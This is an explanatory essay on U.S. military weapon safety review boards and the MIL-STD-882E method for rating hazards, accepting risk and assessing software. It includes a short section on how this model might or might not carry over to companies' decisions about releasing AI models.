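# Military System Safety Review Boards as a Model for Reviewing AI Model Releases

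## What military safety review boards are and why they are compared with AI review

A military safety review board is a standing body of experts that examines the safety work behind a weapon before the armed forces test it or put it into service. Its members do not answer to the office developing the weapon. In the United States, the Navy, the Air Force and the Army each have such a board. Engineers in all three services find and rate hazards under a common standard, MIL-STD-882, and a separate official formally accepts whatever risk remains. These boards are compared with AI review because companies releasing AI models face a similar decision. Someone has to judge whether a model's dangers are small enough before people outside the company start using it.

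### Hazard, mishap and risk

System safety is the engineering discipline of finding hazards in a whole system and removing or reducing them throughout its life. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines the main terms, which can be illustrated with a kitchen.

Suppose an electric kettle's cord hangs over the edge of a counter, where a two-year-old can reach it. The hanging cord is the hazard, a condition that could lead to a mishap. The mishap would be the child pulling the cord and spilling boiling water. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, so the same kettle carries far less risk in a home without small children. A shorter cord removes the hazard, while a warning label helps only if the parents read and remember it. The Department of Defense therefore ranks design changes first among remedies, and signs, training and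 protective equipment last.

In system safety, a "system" includes not only the machine but also the people, facilities and data "needed to perform a designated function within a stated environment". A "mishap" is an unintentional harm, such as a bomb exploding in the ship's magazine, but not the harm it does when it destroys its target as intended.

The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) treats absolute safety as impossible and names maximum combat capability as the ultimate aim, with safety competing against cost, schedule and performance. MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the responsible official is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition sets no numerical limit, so much depends on who that official is and what he or she knows when signing.

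### The carrier fires and the founding of the boards

The Navy's board grew out of two fires on aircraft carriers off Vietnam. On 26 October 1966 a magnesium flare ignited by accident aboard the *Oriskany*, and a panicked sailor threw it back into the flare locker instead of over the side. The fire killed 44 people according to *H-008-6* (Cox, 2017), an official history by the director of the Naval History and Heritage Command, and 45 according to the command's *H-025-2*, another history in the same series.

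The *Forrestal* burned nine months later, on 29 July 1967, as its crew prepared to launch the second strike of the day. When a pilot switched his fighter from external to internal power, an electrical fault fired a rocket across the crowded deck into a parked attack aircraft. Fuel poured out and caught fire, and at least one 1,000-pound bomb fell into the flames. The disaster killed 134 people, injured 161 and destroyed 21 aircraft.

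The bombs are the part of the story most relevant to safety review. They were more than ten years old and in very poor condition, and they had come aboard only the day before, because the Navy was dropping its newer Mark 83 bombs faster than factories could make them. The ship's ordnance officer considered the old bombs an imminent danger and thought the crew should throw them overboard. The commanding officer, Captain John Beling, also considered them an extreme hazard. But getting rid of them would have meant cancelling the day's mission, so, according to Cox, Beling "reluctantly accepted the risk". The ship's specialist firefighters had trained on Mark 83s and expected to have about ten minutes before a bomb in a fire might explode. The first of the old bombs exploded 94 seconds after the fire began and killed nearly all of these firefighters.

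So people on board did identify the hazard, and somebody did accept the risk, but everyone with the standing to object seems also to have needed the strike to go ahead. Some of the problems also began before the equipment reached the ship. The Naval Safety Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA 59) Fire* lists design flaws in the rocket launcher among the causes, along with waivers and improvised changes of procedure under the time pressure of combat. A captain at sea can do very little about a badly designed launcher, but a reviewer who sees the design years earlier can do more.

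It was no clearer afterwards who was responsible. The Navy's investigation cleared Beling. Admiral Ephraim Holmes, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, disagreed and attached a letter of reprimand to the final report, but the Chief of Naval Operations ordered the letter removed. The admirals' disagreement after 134 deaths is a fair argument for deciding in writing beforehand who answers for a risk.

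The Navy ran two investigations. One covered only the *Forrestal* fire, and the other assessed the safety of carrier operations across the whole service, according to Stewart (2004) in *The Impact of the USS Forrestal’s 1967 Fire on United States Navy*. Cox lists the creation of the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board among the major changes that followed. The board's founding year is slightly uncertain, but 1967 has better support than 1968. Caro (2005), who worked at the Navy office that chairs the board, gives 1967 in *Lessons Learned with the Application of MIL-STD-882D*, as does Smith (2015) in *Independent Safety Review Boards*. *Weapons Systems and Explosives Safety in a Joint Warfighting Environment* (2005), a presentation from Caro's office, the Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, gives 1968.

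The new board's job was to give an independent technical opinion on whether a weapon program's safety work was adequate. According to Caro, its members include people from the fleet, naval aviation, the Marine Corps, bomb disposal and environmental health, so those who will live near the weapon serve with those who understand its chemistry.

The Air Force had acted first. According to the instruction that governs its board (Department of the Air Force, 2025), officers recognized the need in early 1965, and it became urgent after a disaster at Bien Hoa air base in South Vietnam that May. By September the service had a Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Group, now the Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) names the Army's equivalent, the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board, alongside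 the other two. In 2005 the Army still divided comparable work among separate boards for fuzes, ignition systems and the release of equipment to troops.

The pressure that Beling faced persists. In a November 2025 memorandum, the Department of the Air Force repeated that no new munition, whatever its source, may enter its inventory without safety certification, and it opened a quicker route for urgent needs. A program that takes that route has 180 days to start pursuing full certification for permanent use.

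### The standard

MIL-STD-882 and the boards have different origins. In the 1940s and 1950s, aircraft designers mostly followed what the Air Force Safety Agency calls the "fly-fix-fly" approach, waiting for an accident and then fixing its cause before the aircraft flew again. Dissatisfaction with this approach led engineers to look for hazards during design instead. In 1962 the Air Force's ballistic missile organization published a safety specification for whole missile systems. Successive rewrites broadened its scope until, in July 1969, the Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-882 for all the services.

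Revision A, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), introduced probability ratings and the idea that somebody must formally accept a risk. Revision B, in 1984, was the first to cover software in detail. Revision D, in 2000, removed the step-by-step tasks during a drive to simplify military purchasing. Revision E restored them on 11 May 2012 and added new methods for software.

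Change 1 to revision E followed on 27 September 2023. Hales (2023) explains in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that, apart from minor edits, it added the protection of civilians to the requirements a program must consider. The Pentagon wanted safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a way to abort after launch. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had listed 62 gaps in the standard and could still recommend revising it, cancelling it or replacing parts of it with civilian standards.

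### The standard, the board and the official who signs

The military arrangement therefore has three parts, a review board, a common standard and formal risk acceptance, and each does a job that the other two do not. The Navy had its board before the services had a common standard, and formal risk acceptance became part of the standard eight years after the first edition.

Engineers use the standard's method to rate every hazard by severity and probability, and the two ratings together determine whether the risk level is High, Serious, Medium or Low. The engineers work for the program manager, the government official responsible for developing and delivering the system. They record each hazard, its rating and what they have done about it in a permanent file called the hazard tracking system.

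The board judges whether they did that work properly. It reads the analyses and test results, questions the program's staff, and issues written findings. Each finding is a deficiency or a required action, and the board tracks it until the program has dealt with it. According to the Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the Navy's board either concurs with a design or declines to, and the program manager must respond with the actions taken or planned.

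Under MIL-STD-882E, a program cannot expose people, equipment or the environment to any remaining known risk until the risk acceptance authority has accepted it. Higher risk levels require a more senior authority, and a program manager can accept only the lower levels.

There are good reasons to separate reviewing a risk from accepting it. A board with no stake in the schedule has little to lose by reporting bad news, and an official who has signed cannot say later that the engineers decided. If the same people did both jobs, they would have their own earlier acceptances to defend at the next review. Separation also has drawbacks. A board that never has to weigh the need for a weapon may ask for more precautions than that need allows, and an official may accept a risk that the board disliked. On the *Forrestal*, one captain heard the objection, weighed it against the mission and accepted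 the risk, all within about a day.

The services divide responsibility for safety decisions somewhat differently. In the Air Force, a munition must be certified before it enters the inventory, and only the board may set the probability of a hazard in the munition itself, even when the aircraft carrying it has its own protections. The board therefore does part of the risk rating as well as the review, but an operational official still decides whether to accept the final risk to the aircraft and its crew.

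### What a developer decides when it releases a model

A general-purpose model is an AI model that people can use for many tasks its developer did not specify. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model responds usefully to what people give it. The model can then draft a contract, write software or answer a question about a rash, all with the same weights.

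Releasing an AI model involves several decisions. The developer picks a version of the model and decides whether to offer it to its own staff, a few customers, anyone with an account, or anyone who wants to download the weights. Releasing the weights is hard to undo, because a company can switch off an online service but cannot recall files that others have copied. The developer also decides what the model may act on, such as a web browser or a customer's files, and which safeguards to use, such as training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring accounts for abuse. Finally, someone has to decide that the testing is sufficient and approve the launch. Developers have their own procedures for this, some with outside reviewers, but no common standard like MIL-STD-882 governs them all.

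The people who know an AI model best usually work for the company that wants to release it, and a competitor's launch date can put pressure on them, much as the day's strike did on Beling aboard the carrier. Some parts of the military arrangement may carry over to AI release decisions, but others may depend on conditions that AI models do not meet.

Some parts of military review look transferable to AI at first sight. A permanent record of hazards, a reviewer from outside the team and a named person's signature do not depend on the product being explosive. Other parts depend on facts about weapons and the governments that buy them. A munition has a designated function and a stated environment, whereas a general-purpose model is valuable largely because it has neither, and the kettle example shows that risk can change greatly when only the surroundings change. The Department of Defense can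 also refuse a contractor's weapon. It employs the board and the official who signs, and a representative of the weapon's users must concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. An AI developer both builds and approves its model, and the customers and bystanders who might be harmed have no such representative.

The definition of a mishap may fit AI least well, because it covers unintentional harm, while much of the concern about AI models is about people using them to do harm on purpose.

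## Rating a hazard and finding who may accept its risk

MIL-STD-882E divides system safety work into eight elements. A program documents its approach, identifies hazards, assesses their risk, identifies ways to reduce it, reduces it, verifies the reduction, has the right official accept the remaining risk, and manages that risk until the system is disposed of. A fictional shipboard rocket launcher, with made-up figures and an electrical fault like the one that started the *Forrestal* fire, illustrates each element.

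### Planning the work and listing the hazards

For element 1, the program manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, which safety requirements apply and how officials will accept each risk. If the contract cites the standard without listing any tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements bind the contractor. The Department of Defense also offers 25 optional tasks, including the detailed hazard analyses, but the contractor has to perform only those that the contract lists by number.

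In element 2, engineers look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the people who use them and their surroundings. They consider the system's whole life, from design to disposal, and draw on accident records from similar systems. For example, they might find that a surge can reach the launcher's firing circuit when the crew switches from external power to the ship's own supply. This is the hazard, and the mishap would be a rocket igniting while sailors are loading the launcher.

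They enter both in the hazard tracking system. For each hazard, it contains the risk ratings, the remedies the program considered, the ones it chose, the evidence that they worked and every acceptance of risk. Since it includes rejected remedies, a reviewer can ask why the program didn't choose them. The government and the contractor both have access, and the government keeps rights to the data.

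The file can hold several ratings of the same hazard. The initial rating stays fixed as a baseline, and the target rating is the level the program manager plans to reach. An event rating covers a particular occasion, such as a sea trial, with the equipment as it is on that day.

### Severity and probability

In element 3, engineers give each hazard a severity category and a probability level. A mishap belongs in a category if it has any one of the effects listed in that category's row of the severity table.

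| Severity | Death, injury or illness | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | One or more lost workdays | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
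| 4 Negligible | No lost workday | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The Catastrophic severity category starts at one death and has no upper limit, so a launcher accident that could kill one sailor gets the same severity rating as the fire that killed 134 people on the *Forrestal*. The scale is therefore coarse for anything that could harm thousands, as some people fear AI models might.

The probability levels have descriptions in words, and Appendix A of the standard adds example figures.

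| Probability | In the life of one item | Example figure |
|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often | 1 in 10 or more |
| B Probable | Will occur several times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that engineers can assume it will not happen | Under 1 in a million |
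| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | None |

The appendix is guidance, so a program may use other figures if it documents them. The program must also choose a denominator, the amount of use over which it counts mishaps. The appendix's suggestions include missile firings, flight hours, miles driven and years of service. The table's descriptions match its figures only if the denominator is suitable. A 1-in-500 chance over an item's whole life does not fit the description "likely to occur sometime", but the same chance every month adds up to about 50% over thirty years.

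The unit of exposure can change a hazard's rating. Suppose the surge from switching a launcher's power has a 1-in-200 chance of firing a rocket in any month of service, which makes the hazard Occasional. If the crew switches power 100 times a month, the chance per switch is 1 in 20,000, which is Remote. The launcher is equally dangerous either way, so a reviewer should check the unit of exposure before the rating.

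The Department of Defense prefers real data on how often something happens, but accepts verbal descriptions of likelihood when no data exist. It treats software separately because engineers cannot estimate a software function's failure rate from past records as they can for hardware.

### The risk matrix

The severity number and the probability letter together form a code, such as 1C, and a matrix converts the code into a risk level.

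| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Counted by the month, the launcher hazard is 1C, or High. As long as the hazard exists and could kill someone, lowering its probability cannot bring the risk below Medium, because only mishaps of Negligible severity can be rated Low. To get below Medium, the program would have to eliminate the hazard or change the design so that the worst possible result is Negligible.

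The matrix determines how senior the official who decides whether to accept a risk must be, but no level in it forbids a program from going ahead. *Safety Process For Navy Gun and Ammunition Systems*, a 2008 briefing by McConkie, Bushor and Filo, shows an older Navy version that ranks the cells from 1 to 20 and groups them into the same four levels as the current matrix. It labels the High group "unacceptable" but, on the same line, names the official who could accept it.

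### Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

In Element 4, the program looks for remedies. The Department of Defense lists five kinds, from most to least effective, and the program should move down the list only when the more effective kinds are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough.

The best remedy is a design or material that removes the hazard. For the launcher, this might be a mechanical igniter that no electrical surge could set off, but the program might reject it as too expensive if it required a new rocket. The second choice is a design change that makes the mishap less likely or less severe, such as shielding the firing circuit and routing it away from the power supply. The third is an engineered device, which for the launcher could be an interrupter, a switch that keeps the igniters physically disconnected until the loaders have left.

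Warning devices are fourth. They help only if people have time to react, so an alarm that sounded as the surge arrived would be too late for the loaders. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment are last. A rule against switching power during loading would cost almost nothing, but it would work only when the crew followed it.

For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, the Department of Defense advises programs not to rely on procedures, training and warnings alone. A crew under pressure may set a procedure aside, as happened on the *Forrestal*, but a shielded circuit works the same however busy the crew is. The standard also bars programs from rating a hazard as Eliminated because of training or warnings, no matter how good they are.

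The order still leaves room for argument, because the stated goal is the lowest acceptable risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", and the program is the first to judge what those constraints allow. A reviewer will find the record of rejected remedies most useful when examining that judgment.

In element 5 the program chooses its remedies and puts them into effect, in this case the shielding and the interrupter. It keeps the loading rule as an extra precaution but doesn't count it in the rating. If the shielding stops 99 of every 100 dangerous surges, the monthly chance of an accident falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000, and the rating moves to 1D, or Serious. If the interrupter also stops 99 of every 100 surges that get through the shielding, the chance falls to 1 in 2 million, and the rating moves to 1E, or Medium.

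Element 6 requires the program to verify that each remedy is in place and show that it works, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. Direct testing could never establish the final figure, because the Navy would need about three million launcher-months without an accident to be 95 percent confident that the monthly chance was below 1 in a million. Testing the interrupter by itself would be much easier, since about 300 trials without a failure would support the claim that it fails less than once in 100.

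The final rating therefore depends on multiplying the two failure rates, which is valid only if the remedies fail independently. If a large surge could both get past the shielding and weld the interrupter shut, the true chance might be close to 1 in 20,000, and the hazard would still be Serious. A reviewer's time is better spent examining that possibility than making either test result more precise.

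### Who signs

Element 7 is risk acceptance, and *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on the engineering of defense systems, names the officials who may accept each level of risk. The program manager may accept Medium and Low risks. Accepting a Serious risk requires an official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs. Accepting a High risk requires the component acquisition executive, the most senior acquisition official in a military department, or the equivalent official for the whole Department of Defense. When several services share a program, the lead service provides the signatures.

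Serious and High risks also require formal concurrence from the user representative, who speaks for the people who will face the danger. When a system enters service, the representative is a command that the military's requirements process has designated. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk. The representative must be equal in rank to the official who accepts the risk, so a program executive officer cannot rely on the concurrence of a junior fleet officer.

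A 2012 briefing in the archive of NDIA, a defense industry association, describes concurrence as a recommendation that the acceptance authority may decline to follow. According to the briefing, each acceptance covers only a particular configuration, use and environment. A signature for the launcher on one class of ship would not cover the same launcher on a truck.

Suppose the Navy wants to begin sea trials after fitting the shielding but before the interrupter is ready. The event rating is 1D, so an official at program executive officer level has to accept the risk, and the command responsible for the trial crew has to concur. Later the interrupter passes its tests and the rating falls to 1E. The program manager can then accept the risk for regular service without anyone else's approval. If the Navy had wanted to hold the trials with the original circuit, the request would have gone to the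 component acquisition executive.

This arrangement saves senior officials from reading about every minor hazard. It also gives a program manager a reason to prefer a rating of 1E to 1D, because the lower rating removes two other people from the decision. The engineers who propose the rating also work for that manager. For munitions, the Air Force reduces this temptation by having its board set the probability.

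The Pentagon considers it essential that someone sign for a risk before people are exposed to it. Hales reports that in 2022 a working group identified 31 civilian standards as possible replacements for MIL-STD-882E and found only one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected that one too, partly because it did not require a risk matrix or approval before exposing people to hazards.

Local rules can still move the decision to accept a risk much closer to the people who want to run the test. For example, a U.S. Air Force supplement from May 2026 lets the commander of the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test center, accept High risks without coordinating with anyone outside the complex. The complex must notify two higher safety offices within five working days after accepting a risk.

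### Which instruction applies, and the officials' new titles

The 2012 text's reference to DoDI 5000.02 for the list of officials is out of date. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), which replaced the old version of that instruction, shows that the engineering rules moved to DoDI 5000.88. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records a change to 5000.02 in April 2026 but none to 5000.88 since its publication in November 2020.

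The titles have changed even though the instruction has not. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers. The chain of authority now runs directly from the program manager to the new executive, according to *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary* notes that Congress established the position in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. Under the U.S. Code, these executives report to the component or service acquisition executive, so the top of the chain has not changed.

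The middle of the chain is less settled. The U.S. Air Force renamed all its program executive officers "portfolio acquisition executives" on 4 July 2026 (*Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*, 2026), and its acquisition guide treats the two titles as synonyms until the policies are updated. In the Air Force, the portfolio acquisition executive is the natural choice to sign for a Serious risk. The U.S. Navy has named interim executives for aviation, mission systems and munitions, with broader authority than their predecessors had.

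The Army has added a layer of acquisition executives. Six portfolio acquisition executives replace its program executive offices, according to the U.S. Army's *The Army’s 2025 Acquisition Reforms Revolutionize Processes To Expedite Cutting-Edge Capabilities*. *Portfolio Acquisition Fires Activates Three Capability Program Executives (CPEs)*, from the military's media service, DVIDS, describes three capability program executives beneath the portfolio executive responsible for missiles and artillery. The instruction's phrase "program executive officer-level" could fit either rank, so an Army program would be wise to settle which one signs before it has a Serious risk to accept.

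The Army's reform also puts requirements, testing and contracting under the same portfolio executive. An official who may have to accept a Serious risk could therefore also control the tests that measure it and the schedule it threatens. The user representative's independence therefore matters more now than before the reform. The representative's position also needs attention, because MIL-STD-882E defines it through a requirements process that the Pentagon replaced in January 2026.

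### After the system enters service

Element 8 continues until the system is disposed of. The program office keeps the hazard tracking system up to date and watches for changes in the equipment, its users, its missions and its accident record. If a known risk proves higher than the accepted rating, someone has to accept it again at the higher level.

Suppose that after two years at sea, salt has corroded the launcher's interrupters and half of them no longer disconnect the igniters. The monthly chance of an accident is now about 1 in 40,000. That makes the hazard Serious again, so the program manager's signature no longer covers it. The Navy must obtain the more senior signature and the user representative's concurrence, or keep crews away from the launcher until it has replaced the corroded parts.

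The choice is hardest when a new risk is High, because the service may already depend on the system. Forbes (2015), in an Air Force briefing, explains that policy then requires the service to accept the risk immediately or stop using the system. It should not keep using the system unless both the acquisition executive and the user representative agree to accept the risk, so either can block its use.

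### Civilian harm and Change 1

Engineers have mostly used this method to protect their own side. McConkie and colleagues defined a safety issue on a Navy gun as a danger that equipment on board poses to the ship, its crew or friendly assets. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers should also consider the public, but the standard's definition of a mishap may still exclude bystander deaths caused by a weapon that works as designed.

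Change 1 dealt with part of this gap. Hales traces the change to the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm. The plan's examples of features to review also included ways to make a weapon safe and to adjust its explosive yield. Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm that includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects that are not lawful military targets. As far as practicable, the definition also covers damage to services civilians depend on. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) gives clean water, food and electricity as examples.

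In practice, the change affects element 1, where a program must write any applicable civilian-harm requirements into its specifications and pass them on to subcontractors. None of the revisions Hales lists changes the severity categories, the risk matrix or the definition of a mishap. An engineer therefore has to ask whether a weapon needs a way to abort after launch, but has no new scale for rating harm to people nearby when the weapon hits its target.

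Change 1 is still in effect. GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists it as the active and most current version, and the Air Force supplement of May 2026 cites it. The organization supporting it has become much weaker. The Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) *DoW 2025 CP CoE Annual Report* (2026) says the Pentagon's center for civilian protection had only nine staff by the end of fiscal year 2025. The DoW Inspector General (2026) found that, after cuts to staff and funding, the department may not be complying with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

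Just Security reported that two senior officials had asked Hegseth to rescind that policy, but the center's June 2026 report still listed it as current guidance. By August, Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration of the program. Meanwhile, engineers have far fewer people to ask about which civilian-harm requirements apply to a new weapon.

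## Rating software by how much control it has

The rocket launcher's ratings depended on failure rates. Engineers could test an interrupter 300 times, or look up how often similar ones had failed, because switches wear and corrode in much the same way wherever the Navy installs them. Software fails when inputs expose a mistake in its design, not because it wears out. Programmers also tend to write a weapon's software for that weapon alone, so engineers have no failure records from similar software to consult. In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense says that determining the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best".

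Testing does not supply the missing number either, because a large program can behave in far more ways than anyone could test. Whitford's *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial* (2015) quotes an interview with the software engineer Watts Humphrey, who had asked Microsoft's Windows staff what share of the possibilities their tests covered. They guessed about 1%, and Humphrey thought that was too high by several orders of magnitude.

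Engineers therefore rate software by the severity of the mishap it could contribute to and by how much control it has over the hardware. The two ratings together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. Smith (2012), in a briefing on the software rules in revision E, traces the approach to the Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Workgroup's *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) and NATO guidance on software in munitions.

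### Five categories of control

Engineers assign a software control category to each function rather than to a whole program, so the same computer might run one function in category 1 and another in category 5.

| Category | What the software can do | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | It controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can catch an error and step in before a mishap | The software that fires a car's airbag |
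| 2 Semi-autonomous | It controls hazardous hardware, but an independent safety mechanism has time to step in | Boiler software, where a separate mechanical cutoff shuts off the gas if the water overheats |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | It issues commands that someone or something else must complete, and several independent protections cover each hazardous condition | Radiotherapy software, where a technician must start the beam and two separate interlocks can block it |
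| 4 Influential | It supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | A car's reminder that a routine service is due |
| 5 No safety impact | It neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies information that matters to safety | The car's music player |

Software that only displays information can still rank high. If an operator must shut a valve immediately when a warning appears on a screen, and a wrong or late reading would let an accident happen, the display belongs in category 2 even though the software does not control the valve. Putting a person between the software and the hardware does not lower the category much unless that person has time to act and another way to know what is happening.

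The "something else" that completes a category 3 command can be software. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide to putting the software rules into practice, defines a "control entity" as a human, other software logic or logic built into a chip. A program could therefore claim category 3 for its software even if only other software checks it, provided the protections are independent.

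A lower category can mean less work, so a reviewer should expect programs to argue for one. Whitford says a program arguing for category 2 should document how it would detect each way the function could fail, and which independent mechanism would then control the hazard. For category 3, it should document the redundant protections and how they deal with each of those failures.

### From control to required work

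The software criticality index comes from a second matrix, which uses the same severity categories as the risk matrix but replaces probability with control.

| Software control category | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
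| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a level of rigor, the set of analyses and tests that the software must go through.

| Index | Analyses required | Testing required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety testing |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety testing |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety testing |
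| 4 | None | Safety testing |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers confirm the rating | None |

*Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment* (Whitford, 2015) describes the four analyses, which examine the software in increasing detail. Requirements analysis checks the written instructions for the software, for example whether they cover an input that arrives late or never. Architecture analysis looks at how the main components divide the job and whether they confirm each other's messages. Design analysis examines timing and the order of events inside the components. In code analysis, engineers read the program, working backward from the points where it makes a dangerous decision, such as whether it is safe to fire.

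In-depth safety testing goes beyond checking that the software meets its requirements. Testers feed it out-of-range or out-of-sequence values, inject faults and overload it. They should try to cause the suspected failures and make the safeguards fail.

An index of 1 means that the software needs the most scrutiny, not that its design is unacceptable. The index is easy to mistake for a risk rating because the two matrices look alike and both use 1 for the worst severity, but the software matrix does not account for how likely a mishap is. Airbag software that could kill someone would have an index of 1 however well its programmers had written it, and finishing all the required work would not change the number.

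The results of that work do feed into the ordinary risk rating of the hazard. Analysts can rate a defect by counting the safeguards that would still prevent a mishap. Under example criteria in an appendix to MIL-STD-882E, a defect that could lead directly to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap is rated High. A defect is rated Serious if one independent interlock or human action would still prevent such a mishap, Medium if two would, and Low if three would.

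If the analysts find nothing wrong, they have more confidence in the software but still no failure rate. The *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook* says that any reduction in likelihood from this work "remains a qualitative engineering judgment". This is the weakest point of the method. The analyses are a sensible way to find mistakes, but no formula converts completed analyses into a probability level on the risk matrix, so two competent teams could assign different levels.

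A guide from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities offers one way around the problem. Engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram of how separate failures combine to cause a mishap, and multiply probabilities along its branches. The guide tells them to assume that the software will fail by setting its failure probability to 1, so any remaining protection must come from something else.

### One hazard under four designs

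Suppose the Navy replaces the launcher's firing panel with a computer. The hazard is that the software could send a fire command while sailors are loading. The mishap is a rocket igniting beside them. Its severity is Catastrophic however the system is designed, so the index depends on what else the designers put between the command and the rocket.

| Design | Category | Index | If the work is missing |
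|---|---|---|---|
| The software detects an incoming missile and fires immediately, and nothing else can stop the rocket | 1 | 1 | High |
| The software can fire by itself, but a separate sensor detects the loaders and disconnects the igniters in time | 2 | 1 | High |
| The software prepares the shot, an officer must turn a key to complete it, and two independent interlocks protect the loaders | 3 | 2 | Serious |
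| The crew fires through separate wiring, and the software only suggests a loading schedule | 4 | 3 | Medium |

The first two designs have the same index but very different risks. Suppose the software fails and sends the command during loading. In the first design, nothing prevents the accident. In the second, if the disconnecting device fails once in 100 attempts, the chance of an accident falls to 1 in 100. In the third, two interlocks that each fail once in 100 attempts would reduce it to 1 in 10,000 if they fail independently. The officer might also decline to turn the key.

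Adding the sensor therefore makes the loaders much safer but doesn't reduce the programmers' work. For a Catastrophic hazard, the required work falls only when the design reaches category 3, where engineers no longer have to analyze the code. For a Critical hazard, it falls when the design moves from category 1 to category 2.

The *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook* says the index is most useful early on, when designers are still deciding which jobs to give to software. They can then reduce the software's autonomy, put dangerous functions in fewer modules and separate those modules from the rest. The handbook notes that developers often choose software to save weight, power or maintenance when a device without software would do the same job. That device would still need a safety assessment, but probably a cheaper one.

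Redundancy inside the computer can also lower the index. Whitford's example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight software runs in three similar channels. Each channel has three "lanes" written in different programming languages, so one programming mistake is less likely to affect them all.

The fourth design's index of 3 depends on a loose reading of the rules. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, and MIL-STD-882E uses that term only where the worst consequence is Marginal or Negligible. Under a strict reading, category 4 could never apply to a Catastrophic hazard, although the matrix has a cell for that combination. A reviewer should ask how the crew uses the information. If the loaders relied on the suggested schedule to know when the launcher was safe, the software would have more control than its category implied.

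### When a program leaves the work undone

Programs run short of time and money, and contracts sometimes omit the required analyses. If the work is missing or incomplete, the Department of Defense requires the program to record the software's contribution to risk as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 or Low for index 4. The program manager must then decide whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the proper authority can accept the risk, and must document that decision.

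If the program skipped the code analysis for the launcher's first design, it would have to record the software's risk contribution as High, even if it had finished the other three analyses. The component acquisition executive would then decide whether to accept the risk, and the user representative would have to concur. For the fourth design, the risk recorded for the missing work would be only Medium, so the program manager could accept it personally.

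This rule penalizes a program most for leaving software unexamined where that software matters most. It also stops a program from treating the absence of known defects as evidence of safety when nobody has looked for them. But "High" may mean either that engineers found a serious danger or that they never did the work. An official about to sign should ask which it is, because a known defect may have a known remedy, whereas unexamined software might be fine or might be worse than anyone supposes.

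Incomplete safety work seems to have been common in 2015, when Whitford described the problem to the defense industry. Programs often assigned an index, labeled certain requirements "safety", tested those requirements and stopped there. At best, this gave the safety boards the evidence needed for index 3. If a function had an index of 1 or 2, the program then had to record an unknown High or Serious risk and find someone to accept it.

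### The joint implementation guide

The standard's table of required work is short, and an instruction like "analyze the design" leaves many decisions to the engineer. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, criticize the military standard for giving little guidance on which analyses or remedies each level of risk requires. They suggest borrowing methods from ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems in cars.

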